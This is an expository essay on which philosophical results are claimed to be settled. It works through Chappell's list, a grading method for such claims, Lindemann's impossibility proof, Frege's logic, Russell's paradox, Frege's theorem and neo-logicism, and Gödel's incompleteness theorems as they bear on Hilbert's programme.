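# Case studies offered as settled results in philosophy

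## Which philosophical results are said to be settled, and how to check the claim

Philosophers disagree about most of the large questions, such as whether there is a god, whether people have free will, and how the mind relates to the body. Some nevertheless hold that philosophy has settled a number of narrower questions, and they usually defend this claim with examples. Nearly every list of examples includes Edmund Gettier's argument about knowledge and Saul Kripke's about necessity, and several include theorems of logic.

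### The lists

Richard Chappell's 2008 blog post *Examples of Solved Philosophy* lists eight claims that he thought at least as well established as most scientific results. He wrote that knowledge does not require certainty, and that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. He rejected psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever act for their own good, and rational egoism, the theory that reason requires them to. He held that moral principles can take circumstances into account and still be objective, that valuing tolerance need not lead to moral relativism, and that whether God exists is a separate question from whether there is anything people ought to do. He also wrote that seeing a red herring can be evidence that all ravens are black, while seeing a black raven is not always evidence for it, and that "cats are animals" is not true by definition, although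 nothing could be a cat without being an animal. The post adds four claims he called slightly more controversial, including that capitalism is not intrinsically just and that an ultimate desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake, can be irrational.

Chappell's readers objected at once. One thought the claim about knowledge was a matter of how words are defined, and that most of the other claims solved problems philosophers had created themselves. Chappell agreed that he was mostly correcting errors, but said that people outside philosophy commonly make them, and he thought it noteworthy that philosophers can refute them. Another reader, who shared many of the views on the list, could not tell whether philosophers had solved the problems or had merely come to agree under threat of ostracism. A reader signing as Epictetus pointed to people who look at Gettier's cases and see knowledge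 there. He argued that Chappell had to either accept them as counterexamples or explain what would count as one. Chappell answered that such people have misunderstood the case or, more likely, attach a slightly different concept to the word "knowledge", and he admitted that this makes the claim less interesting. The item about God was called "wildly controversial". Chappell replied that he had claimed only that there could be right and wrong without God, leaving open what God might have to do with which acts are right. He put those who deny this claim on a par with people who dispute evolution.

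In that discussion, one reader claimed it had been conclusively demonstrated that free will is incompatible with determinism (the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens), and a later one argued that only a view on which the two are compatible makes sense. When a participant in *Settled questions in philosophy*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduced Chappell's list, Chappell wrote that the claim about irrational desires probably did not belong on it, though he still thought the claim was probably true.

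In *What Philosophers Know*, Gary Gutting closely read three achievements for which many of his colleagues had made some of the strongest claims: W. V. O. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, Kripke's revival of necessity in metaphysics, and Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He found no decisive argument in the texts for the conclusions that made them famous. He thought philosophers had instead learned from them mainly how certain distinctions work and where they stop applying. He came close to reversing the usual verdict on Gettier, since he held that years of work on the counterexamples had shown the old definition to be fundamentally sound over a large but limited domain.

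*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) quotes the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen's remark that "there is almost no thesis in philosophy about which philosophers agree", and that any thesis most of them do affirm is a negative one. His examples are that knowledge is not simply justified true belief and that formalism, roughly the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules, is the wrong philosophy of mathematics. Chalmers tested this informally by asking philosophers online for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. The answers ranged from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to Russell's refutation of one of Frege's axioms, and Chalmers found that the great majority were arguments against some fairly specific view.

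Others who have drawn up lists report much the same. In *Progress and Historical Reflection in Philosophy*, Thomas Grundmann gives thirteen results that he considers almost universally accepted, and he notes that philosophers agree that a view is wrong far more often than they agree on a positive answer. In *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy*, Elijah Millgram (2011) adds conditional results, and he shows how little they can amount to with a joke borrowed from Ernest Nagel, that given ham, and given eggs, we would have ham and eggs. Bryan Frances counts more generously in *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress*, including agreement about what the reasons for and against a view are, and elementary truths about basic notions. According to *200 Philosophical Facts*, a discussion on the Philosophy Forum, he later listed 200 facts. He calls many of them trivial but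 denies that this makes them inconsequential.

Philosophers also disagree about how much progress these results amount to. Chalmers holds that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than natural scientists and mathematicians have. Daniel Stoljar, whom he cites as an optimist, answers that philosophers have solved a fair number of big questions and now argue over new questions on the same topics.

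### Some terms

Several of the claims depend on three distinctions that are easily confused with one another. "A priori" and "a posteriori" concern how a person can know something. It is knowable a priori that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Ann is taller than Carla, because nobody has to measure them to know this. It is knowable only a posteriori that Ann is taller than Ben, because somebody has to look. "Necessary" and "contingent" concern how things could have been. It is necessary that seven eggs do not divide into two equal shares of whole eggs. It is contingent that there are seven eggs in the box, since someone might have eaten one. "Analytic" and "synthetic" concern what makes a sentence true. "A fortnight is fourteen days" is analytic because it is true by the meaning of its words alone. "Last fortnight was wet" is synthetic because its truth also depends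 on the weather.

The item about cats is meant to show that a truth can be necessary without being analytic, though one might expect every necessary truth to be both analytic and a priori. In the LessWrong thread, Chappell explained that people use "cat" for certain creatures around them, whatever those creatures turn out to be. If they turned out to be cleverly disguised robots, we would conclude that cats are robots rather than that there are no cats. So being an animal is not part of the word's meaning. But if cats are in fact animals, as everyone believes, then a robot that merely looked like a cat would not be one in any possible world.

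An analysis of a concept gives conditions met by everything that falls under the concept and by nothing else. Philosophers also analyse kinds of sentence, by stating what such sentences really mean. Suppose someone proposes that an uncle is a brother of one of your parents. The man who married your aunt is a counterexample, because he is an uncle but not a brother of either parent. One counterexample is enough to refute the proposal as stated. The proposer can reply that she meant uncles by blood, and then the argument is often about whether that revision is fair.

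A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of starting sentences (the axioms), and rules for deriving further sentences, all explicit enough that a machine could check a proof. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess but no strategy can read the record of a game and confirm that each move was legal.

### What "settled" means

A commenter in the LessWrong thread distinguished two meanings of the word. It can mean that someone has the correct answer, or that the correct answer is also widely accepted and uncontroversial, so that a newcomer can find it in a textbook. These meanings are far apart, because a person may well have the right answer to the problem of free will while nobody else has reason to think so. Chalmers makes a similar distinction about knowledge. A good argument may give one person knowledge of its conclusion even when equally able colleagues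 reject it, but a community whose experts seriously disagree does not collectively know the answer.

Someone judging a claim from outside needs the public sense of "settled". In this sense, a claim is settled when competent people who know the arguments no longer dispute it, for reasons they can state. The reasons matter because agreement alone proves little, since a discipline can converge on something false, as Grundmann points out.

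### Six checks and four grades

The checks below are this report's own working method, not an established one in philosophy, though several borrow from Gutting and Chalmers. They go in order, because a mistake about the exact claim makes the later checks unreliable.

1. State the exact claim. Famous results go by short names, and a short name can cover several claims of very different strength. Gutting mentions hearing that Kripke proved that there are "necessary a priori truths", apparently a slip for "a posteriori". Arithmetic is full of necessary truths that we know a priori, so that version would have surprised hardly anyone. Without this check, agreement about a weak claim passes for agreement about a strong one.

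2. Check the proof or argument. This means reading the original and asking what follows from what. A person who goes by reputation may take for a proof what is really an attractive picture, worked out with great skill, which is how Gutting came to regard the famous texts of Quine and Kripke.

3. Find the bridge premise, the assumption that leads from what someone has proved or shown to the philosophical conclusion. Chalmers argues that theorems and observations almost never yield a strong philosophical conclusion by themselves, and that the premise connecting them to one is often about as controversial as the conclusion. If nobody looks for it, the certainty of the theorem seems to extend to whatever people go on to conclude from it.

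4. List the surviving replies. These grant what the critic has shown and still keep the view under attack. One argument that Chalmers's respondents named runs as follows: a surgeon could save several patients by killing one healthy person for his organs, and simple utilitarianism, which tells everyone to do whatever produces the most good, seems to recommend it. Two-level utilitarians agree that the surgeon must not do it. They keep the theory for choosing rules and habits, and one of the rules it favours forbids surgeons to kill. The argument has removed one version of utilitarianism, and a critic who stops there will think that the whole family has gone.

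5. See who still dissents, and why. What the dissenters know and can say matters more than how many they are. Quine's case is a warning, since a clear majority of the philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted the very distinction that he had reputedly abolished. Chalmers thinks that its unpopularity in the decades after Quine's paper had something to do with Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. Asking only the winning side would have hidden this at the time.

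6. See what remains in use. A distinction or technique can outlive the thesis that it first served. Philosophers who reject Kripke's general account of reference can still use his idea of a rigid designator, a term that stands for the same thing in every possible situation, to tell names from descriptions; the example is Gutting's. A judge who skips this check will write off as a failure a case that left something valuable behind.

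Each claim then gets one of four grades. A claim is *proved* if it follows from assumptions that no one in the field disputes, by a proof that competent people have checked. It is *accepted* if there is no such proof but few or no informed people still dissent. It is a *majority view* if most informed people hold it but a substantial minority still gives reasons against it, and *disputed* if most informed people do not hold it. Only proved and accepted claims count as settled. Telling an accepted claim from a majority view takes judgement, because no fixed percentage separates them. Different parts of one case can also get different grades. For example, a theorem may be proved while the philosophical moral drawn from it is disputed.

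### The top grade: squaring the circle

The clearest cases of proved claims come from mathematics. Chalmers estimates that mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, with universal consensus, and he thinks no problem in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has been solved to that standard. An older mathematical problem shows what it takes for a claim to count as proved. Greek geometers wanted to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, in finitely many steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The claim is that no such construction exists in the ordinary Euclidean plane.

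The proof has two parts. If the circle's radius is 1, its area is π, so the square must have sides of length √π. Each step of a construction finds a point where lines or circles meet, and that point's coordinates come from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking square roots. Any number reached this way is algebraic, meaning that it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. If √π were algebraic, π would be too.

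In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic. Building on Charles Hermite's work on the number e, he showed that if a is a nonzero algebraic number, then e^a is not algebraic. Since e^(iπ) = −1, where i is the square root of −1, and −1 is algebraic, iπ cannot be algebraic. But i is algebraic, because it solves x² + 1 = 0, and the product of two algebraic numbers is always algebraic. So π is not algebraic, and squaring the circle with straightedge and compass is impossible.

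The claim needs the word "Euclidean" because János Bolyai found circles that can be squared in the hyperbolic plane, where Euclid's axiom about parallel lines fails. The bridge premise, that compass and straightedge yield only those five operations, is a theorem of coordinate geometry. One could reply that Archimedes squared the circle with the help of a spiral, or that draughtsmen can come as close as they like with compass and straightedge. Neither fact shows that those two tools can square the circle exactly, which was the view under attack.

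Some people have continued to dispute the result. In 1897 the Indiana House of Representatives passed a bill based on a physician's supposed solution, and the state Senate shelved it. Such dissenters have not found a gap in Lindemann's proof, so they do not affect the grade. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempted solutions in 1775, when the impossibility was roughly what the scale above calls accepted. Lindemann's proof moved it to proved more than a century later. Mathematicians still use his theorem about e^a to show that other numbers, such as the natural logarithm of 2, are not algebraic.

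## Separating a method from the theory it served: Frege's logic and logicism

Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a mathematician at the University of Jena, devised a new logic to prove that arithmetic is part of logic. Logicians, mathematicians and linguists still use his method, but the system in which he tried to complete the proof was inconsistent, meaning that its own rules allow one to prove a contradiction. A philosopher who offers "Frege's logic" as a settled result may therefore be making any of several claims, which are not all equally well established.

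### Every student and some book

"Some book was read by every student" implies "every student read some book". The reverse does not follow, because each student may have read a different book. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers wanted examples of problems that philosophers had solved, Garfield and Heck (2005) each offered one. Heck's was the problem of explaining why the implication holds in only one direction.

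Logicians in Aristotle's tradition had trouble with this. They split each sentence into a subject and a predicate, and sorted sentences into forms such as "All S are P" and "Some S are P". On that scheme "every student read some book" is "All S are P", where P is "readers of some book". "Some book was read by every student" is "Some B are Q", where Q is "things that every student read". The scheme does not break P and Q into parts, so the two sentences have no term in common and no rule can lead from one to the other. Medieval logicians wrote rules for many such cases, but they had no general method.

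Frege's method uses variables, such as x and y, to mark places in a sentence, and quantifiers to state whether everything or at least one thing fills a place. ∀x means "everything, x, is such that" and ∃y means "there is at least one thing, y, such that". Let → mean "if … then" and ∧ mean "and", and let Sx stand for "x is a student", By for "y is a book" and Rxy for "x read y". The two sentences become:

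- Every student read some book: ∀x(Sx → ∃y(By ∧ Rxy))
- Some book was read by every student: ∃y(By ∧ ∀x(Sx → Rxy))

The formulas contain the same pieces in a different order. The scope of a quantifier is the part of the formula it governs. If ∃y lies inside the scope of ∀x, the book may vary with the student, but if ∀x lies inside the scope of ∃y, the same book must work for every student.

To prove the implication, suppose that every student read a certain book b. Then any student we choose read b, and so read some book. Since it doesn't matter which student we choose, every student read some book. To see that the reverse fails, suppose that Ann and Ben are the only students, that Ann read only *Emma* and that Ben read only *Dracula*. Every student read some book, but they have no book in common. Mathematicians often rely on the same distinction. For every whole number there is a larger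 one, but no whole number is larger than every whole number.

The implication provably holds in only one direction. Applying this result to the English sentences requires the accepted premise that the formulas capture what those sentences mean. Heck credits Frege with the broad outlines of a solution but adds that the details can still be worked out in different ways. For example, Frege's formula turns "every student" into "everything, if it is a student", although the two words seem to form a unit in English. Many linguists prefer to treat them as a unit, and they count the same inferences about students and books as valid.

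### What Frege and Peirce each found

Frege published his logic in 1879 in an 88-page booklet, the *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script"). The introduction to its English translation credits him with a logic of "not" and "if" in which the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, with the theory of quantifiers, and with a system in which each derivation depends only on the form of the expressions. It also credits him with a purely logical definition of what it is for one thing to follow another in a series, which he later needed for the numbers.

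These rested on a new way to divide a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023) quotes an example from the book, the claim that hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide. If we treat "hydrogen" as replaceable by "oxygen" or "nitrogen", Frege calls "hydrogen" the argument and the rest the function. We can equally well treat "carbon dioxide" as the argument. A sentence therefore has no single subject, and a verb like "read" has two places, each of which can take a quantifier. Frege also allowed quantifiers over functions, so one can generalise about concepts and relations as well as objects. First-order logic has quantifiers over objects only, and second-order logic adds quantifiers over concepts and relations.

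The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Oscar Howard Mitchell developed quantifiers independently of Frege. Mitchell published a notation for "every" and "some" in 1883, and Peirce published a fuller one with variables in 1885. Historians still argue about what was new in Frege's work, and Hilary Putnam and George Boolos have written against giving him credit for all of modern logic. If anything, the independent discovery supports the method, because Peirce did not share Frege's aim of reducing arithmetic to logic, so the reasons for using quantifiers cannot depend on that aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, logicians still accept the terms in which Frege analysed quantified statements and proof.

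People sometimes go further and claim that this logic, in its standard or "classical" form, is the one correct logic, but this is disputed. Intuitionists, who tie the truth of a mathematical statement to our being able to prove it, reject the law that every statement is either true or false. Relevance logicians reject the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Pluralists think more than one logic is correct. All of these groups use ∀ and ∃, and an intuitionist can accept every step of the proof about the students, so the usefulness of quantifiers does not show which view is correct. A later section covers what philosophers say about classical logic in surveys.

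### Basic Law V and Russell's paradox

Logicism is the thesis that arithmetic is logic. In the weaker form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logicism and Neologicism* (2013), everything that mathematicians can prove in arithmetic is a kind of logical truth; in the stronger form, every truth of arithmetic is. Frege was arguing against Immanuel Kant, who held that we know arithmetic a priori but that it is synthetic and rests on a special faculty of intuition. Frege counted a truth as analytic if it has a proof that uses only general laws of logic and definitions, a narrower criterion than "true by meaning alone".

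Frege began by asking what a statement of number is about. Someone who points at a mass of soldiers and asks "how many?" has not yet asked a definite question, since the answer may be 1 army, 200 companies or 24,000 people. The number belongs to a concept, such as "company in this army". But Frege also thought that numbers are objects, because we say things like "the number of planets is eight". He identified these objects using the extension of a concept, which is roughly the set of things that fall under it. He took the number of planets to be, roughly, the extension that contains all the concepts with exactly as many instances as "planet".

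He then needed a law about extensions. Writing εF for the extension of the concept F, and ↔ for "if and only if", he laid down Basic Law V:

εF = εG ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

Two concepts have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. In the preface to the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* ("Basic Laws of Arithmetic", 1893), Frege wrote that, as far as he could see, this was the only one of his basic laws that anyone could dispute. In 1902, as the second volume was going to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in his system.

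The contradiction comes from the concept R, "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under". In symbols, Rx means ∃F(x = εF ∧ ¬Fx), where ¬ means "not". For example, the extension of "is a cat" is not a cat, so it falls under R. Let r be the extension of R.

1. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under.
2. Since r is also the extension of R, εF = εR.
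3. By Basic Law V, exactly the same things fall under F and R. But r does not fall under F, so r does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So r does not fall under R.
5. But then r is the extension of a concept, namely R, that it does not fall under. That is what it takes to fall under R, so r does fall under R, and this contradicts step 4.

The derivation uses only the left-to-right half of the law, in step 3. It also assumes that every condition we can write down determines a concept, and that every concept has an extension. We can see why these assumptions clash by counting. Among three objects, there are eight ways of choosing which ones fall under a concept, from none to all three. By the law, each choice must have a different extension. Extensions are themselves objects, so there would have to be at least eight objects, but there are only three. Georg Cantor had shown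 that the same mismatch arises when there are infinitely many objects.

Frege proposed a repair in an appendix to the second volume. Under the amended law, two concepts have the same extension if and only if the same things fall under both, with the possible exception of that extension itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998), Quine later showed that this law allows at most one object, too few for arithmetic. Frege eventually gave up logicism.

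Russell proved that Frege's system is inconsistent, but strictly he refuted only the combination of Basic Law V with the other two assumptions. Several logicians have since kept the law and limited the conditions that determine concepts, and the resulting systems are consistent. In these systems, however, mathematical induction, the principle that a property belongs to every number if 0 has it and it passes from each number to the next, covers only the concepts that remain. Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proves a version of Basic Law V for definable classes inside ordinary set theory. He calls his account deflationary, since anything one can say with his extensions one can also say without them. His proof relies on the axioms of set theory, so it does not support the thesis that arithmetic is logic.

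Bentzen (2026), in *Frege's logic in Grundgesetze is nonclassical*, argues that Frege's system without Basic Law V differs from the logic in today's textbooks because of a sign that modern logicians usually leave out. Frege put a horizontal stroke in front of an expression to form a name of the True if the expression named the True, and of the False otherwise. Bentzen interprets the system with three values, 0 for false and both 1 and 2 for true, and lets the stroke turn a 2 into a 1. All of Frege's axioms and rules, apart from those concerning extensions, hold under this interpretation. Yet a true expression with value 2 is not identical to the same expression with a stroke in front, although Frege clearly meant it to be. His rules therefore do not fix the meaning of the stroke, and the logic still in use is a version that later logicians cleaned up.

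### Frege's theorem

Frege had considered a simpler principle about numbers before he settled on extensions. Write #F for "the number of Fs". The principle is

#F = #G ↔ F ≈ G

where F ≈ G means that some relation pairs each F with exactly one G and each G with exactly one F. A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate, in Frege's illustration, knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Philosophers call this Hume's Principle, after a remark by David Hume. It looks like Basic Law V, but it gives the same number to many different concepts, so it does not demand more objects than there are.

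The principle is consistent, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* has a short proof. Let the only objects be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If exactly n of them fall under a concept, let #F be n + 1, and if infinitely many do, let #F be 0. Two concepts then get the same number exactly when their instances pair off. (This takes for granted that ordinary mathematics is itself consistent, which nobody in the field seriously doubts.)

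Frege's theorem is that second-order logic plus Hume's Principle yields the standard axioms of arithmetic, which go back to Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano. The proof starts with three definitions. Zero is the number of things not identical to themselves. A number m comes immediately before n if some concept has n instances and setting one aside leaves m. A natural number is anything that has every property that belongs to 0 and always passes from a number to the next. This last definition expresses the idea of "and so on" without counting steps.

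It follows at once that 0 is a natural number. Nothing comes before 0, because a concept with an instance to set aside cannot pair off with one that has no instances. No two numbers have the same next number, because if two concepts pair off and we set aside one instance of each, the remaining instances still pair off, after at most one swap. Induction is built into the definition of a natural number. The hard part is to prove that every natural number has a next one, which Frege did by counting the numbers themselves. There is one number up to and including 0, there are two up to and including 1, and in general the number of numbers from 0 to n comes next after n. He proved this by induction, and the proof works only because numbers are objects and can themselves fall under concepts.

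Frege's proof that arithmetic follows from Hume's Principle in second-order logic, now called Frege's theorem, went unnoticed for decades because Russell's paradox overshadowed it. Charles Parsons pointed out in 1965 that Hume's Principle is strong enough for the derivation, and Crispin Wright carried out most of it in 1983. Richard Heck showed in 1993 that Frege himself had needed Basic Law V only to obtain Hume's Principle, and that his later proofs made no essential use of the law.

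People with no stake in logicism have found uses for Frege's theorem. Pal (2026), in *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem*, applies it to experiments with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no number words. When participants could lay each balloon beside a spool of thread, 13 out of 14 in one village matched the numbers without error. They did much worse when the spools were out of sight. Pal suggests that they have the pairing relation on the right of Hume's Principle but lack what the number operator # supplies, a lasting token for the number. The paper has no new data. In a village without training, only 2 out of 14 managed even the direct matching without error. Pal's explanation, that training stretches the ability to pair things off, makes the proposal harder to test.

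### Whether Hume's Principle makes arithmetic logic

Arithmetic cannot be derived from second-order logic alone, because arithmetic requires infinitely many objects and the axioms of second-order logic are true even if only one exists. Some further principle has to guarantee that there are infinitely many. This is a good reason for the view, now widely accepted according to *What is Neologicism?* (Linsky and Zalta 2014), that mathematics is not derivable from logic alone. If logicism is read strictly, as the claim that it is, then logicism is widely accepted to be false.

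Neo-logicists reply that Hume's Principle is a definition, or close to one. This premise takes them from Frege's theorem to the conclusion that arithmetic is analytic. The programme is chiefly the work of Wright and Bob Hale, and their *Logicism in the Twenty-first Century* (2005) presents it as a continuation of Frege's. In their view, the principle explains what "the number of Fs" (#F) means. Every concept pairs off with itself, so the principle implies that #F = #F. They argue that an expression that works as a name in a true sentence of this kind refers to something, so numbers exist, and we know this by understanding the explanation.

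The claim that Frege's theorem shows arithmetic to be analytic is disputed. Critics ask how a definition can guarantee that infinitely many objects exist. If the knives pair off with the plates, that seems to be a fact about knives and plates, and it is not obvious why it should imply, by meaning alone, that there is a further object which is their number. Boolos, who did much to make Frege's theorem known, doubted that Hume's principle is analytic.

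If Hume's Principle may serve as a definition, so, it seems, may other principles of the same form, and some of those are unacceptable (the "bad company" problem). Basic Law V is inconsistent, but requiring consistency does not exclude all the others. Wright himself discussed the Nuisance Principle, on which two concepts have the same "nuisance" if and only if they differ over at most finitely many objects. It is true in every finite world and false in every infinite one, where it would require more nuisances than there are objects. Hume's Principle is true only in infinite worlds, so the two principles cannot both be true, although each is consistent.

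Wright answered that a proper definition must be conservative, meaning that it has no new consequences for anything except the objects it introduces. The Nuisance Principle fails this test because it implies that there are only finitely many zebras, and Hume's Principle passes. But Alan Weir then found pairs of principles that are each consistent and conservative but contradict each other, because they require universes of different infinite sizes. Philosophers have since proposed further conditions. To meet the objection, they need a condition that they can justify without first assuming that Hume's Principle is acceptable.

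Frege rejected Hume's Principle as a definition for a different reason. It determines when the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs, but not whether the number of planets is Julius Caesar. We know that it isn't, but this doesn't follow from the principle, and Frege thought an adequate definition should settle what kind of thing a number is. Hale and Wright reply that each kind of object has its own standard of identity. They argue that pairing off decides whether numbers are the same but has nothing to do with whether someone is the same person, so no person is a number. This adds a theory of kinds to a supposedly simple explanation. Alternatively, one can state separately that numbers exist and when two of them are identical. That removes the puzzle about Caesar, but it leaves the existence of numbers as a bare axiom.

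Philosophers also disagree about whether second-order logic is logic. Quine thought it was set theory in disguise, since "there is a concept" seems to assert that something exists. Boolos proposed reading such quantifiers as plurals, so that "there are some critics who admire only one another" commits us only to critics. His reading covers concepts but not relations, so it does not cover the definition of ≈, which begins with "there is a relation". Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds another difficulty, since it implies that no system of rules can derive everything that follows from second-order premises. According to Logic Matters' *Logicisms and Gödel's Theorem*, Fabian Pregel argues in a paper for *Mind* that Hale and Wright waver in their main writings over how to respond, and that Wright's longer discussion of 2020 does not succeed either.

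## Checking what a theorem refutes: Gödel and Hilbert's programme

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, one of which raises the problem for neo-logicists just discussed, are better known for ending David Hilbert's programme, another attempt to secure the foundations of mathematics. The theorems refute the programme only with a further premise, because they are about formal systems and Hilbert never exactly defined the kind of reasoning his programme relied on.

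### What Hilbert hoped to prove

Russell's paradox and other contradictions in set theory had made mathematicians uneasy about reasoning with infinite collections. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, thought they should give up many of their usual proofs. Hilbert wanted to keep them all. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach 2005) describes the plan Hilbert put forward in 1921, which was to formalise classical mathematics in axiomatic systems and then prove by restricted, "finitary" means that these systems are consistent.

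Finitary reasoning is concrete reasoning about finite strings of symbols. If we write numbers as rows of strokes, we can see that ||| followed by || is the same row as || followed by |||, without any theory of infinite sets. A general finitary statement is about whichever rows we are given, and does not treat the numbers as a completed infinite set. A formal proof is also a finite string, even if its subject is infinite sets. So the statement that no string is a proof of 0 = 1 is finitary, and Hilbert hoped to prove it by means that even Brouwer would accept.

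A finitary proof of consistency would have justified infinite mathematics as a tool. Suppose a system that uses infinite sets proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If some even number were an exception, a finite calculation would show it, and the system could reproduce that calculation. The system would then prove both the conjecture and a counterexample to it, so it would be inconsistent. A finitary proof that the system is consistent would therefore let us trust the conjecture for every even number we might try, whatever we think of infinite sets.

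### The two theorems

Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, they apply to any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. A formal system, in this sense, has axioms that a machine could recognise. The first theorem is that F's language contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

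Dropping any of the conditions makes the result fail. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a system of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication proves or disproves every sentence in its language. A system with all the true sentences of arithmetic as its axioms would too, but no machine could recognise those axioms. An inconsistent system proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent.

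### How the proof works

Our example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for 0, the next number, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula in its language. PA is about numbers, so Gödel first let numbers stand for formulas. If we give the symbol 0 the code 1 and the symbol = the code 2, we can code the formula 0 = 0 as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so we can recover the formula from 90. We can code a proof, which is a sequence of formulas, in the same way.

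Checking a proof is mechanical, so it can be done by calculating with codes. PA has a formula Proof(x, y) that is true when x codes a proof of the formula coded by y, and PA can prove or refute it for any two particular numbers. The provability predicate, Prov(y), means that there is an x such that Proof(x, y). Let ⌜A⌝ be the code of the sentence A.

The next step is the diagonal lemma, which Rudolf Carnap stated in general form in 1934. For any formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that PA proves

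D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

To prove the lemma, let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Let k be the code of the formula A(d(x)), and let D be the sentence A(d(k)). We get D by putting k in place of the variable in the formula with code k, so d(k) is the code of D, and PA can prove this by calculation. The same lemma underlies Tarski's theorem that arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic, which the next section covers.

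Gödel's sentence G comes from letting A(x) be "x is not provable", so that PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). Suppose PA proves G, and let m be the code of a proof. Then PA also proves that m codes a proof of G, so it proves Prov(⌜G⌝) and therefore ¬G, which makes it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true, because it holds exactly when PA has no proof of it.

Showing that PA does not prove ¬G is harder. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not code one. That is strange but not a contradiction, since it doesn't make both a sentence and its negation provable. Gödel ruled this out by assuming omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency.

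In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption by using a different sentence, R, which holds exactly when every proof of R has a larger code than some proof of ¬R. Suppose PA is consistent. If PA proved R, with m coding a proof, it would also prove that no number below m codes a proof of ¬R. It would therefore prove ¬R, contradicting its consistency. If PA proved ¬R, with k coding a proof, it would also prove that no number up to k codes a proof of R. It would therefore prove that any proof of R has a larger code than k, and hence prove R, again contradicting its consistency.

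For the second theorem, let Con(PA) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝). We have just argued that if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, describes the essential step, which is to carry out this argument inside PA. PA then proves Con(PA) → G, so if it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

This step depends on three facts about the provability predicate, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sets out:

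- if PA proves A, then PA proves that A is provable;
- PA proves that if A and A → B are both provable, B is provable too;
- PA proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem. Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the details in 1939, in a textbook on Hilbert's programme, which the theorem had damaged. Logicians have since checked the proofs of both incompleteness theorems many times, and computers have checked formal versions, so both count as proved.

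Neither theorem implies that a sentence is unprovable by every means. If we add Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom, the larger system proves G, though it has an unprovable sentence of its own.

### From the theorem to the programme

If someone found a finitary proof that PA is consistent, and PA could reproduce it, then PA would prove Con(PA), which is impossible by the second theorem. The bridge premise is that PA can carry out all finitary reasoning. A finitary consistency proof for set theory would be no easier to find, because set theory contains arithmetic, so any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in set theory.

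Gödel was careful about this premise. Right after stating the second theorem, he wrote that it did not contradict Hilbert's viewpoint, because there might be finitary proofs that his formal system could not express. John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's programme, was quicker to give the programme up. He heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, and by November he had found the second independently. He wrote to Gödel that the question about foundations now had a negative answer, because classical mathematics had no rigorous justification. Hilbert refused to accept this. Sergei Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) quotes Hilbert's 1934 remark that Gödel's result only required a "sharper" use of the finitary standpoint.

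Gödel later became more confident of the premise. By 1933 he thought that arithmetic could formalise all the finitary methods anyone had used, and in 1958 he wrote that a consistency proof for arithmetic needs abstract concepts that go beyond finitary methods. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, reports that in the early 1970s Gödel told the logician Gerald Sacks that Hilbert's programme was still very much alive. This is a second-hand report of a private conversation, from an author who wants to revive the programme. The remark is also compatible with what Gödel wrote in 1958, if he meant consistency proofs that use more than finitary methods.

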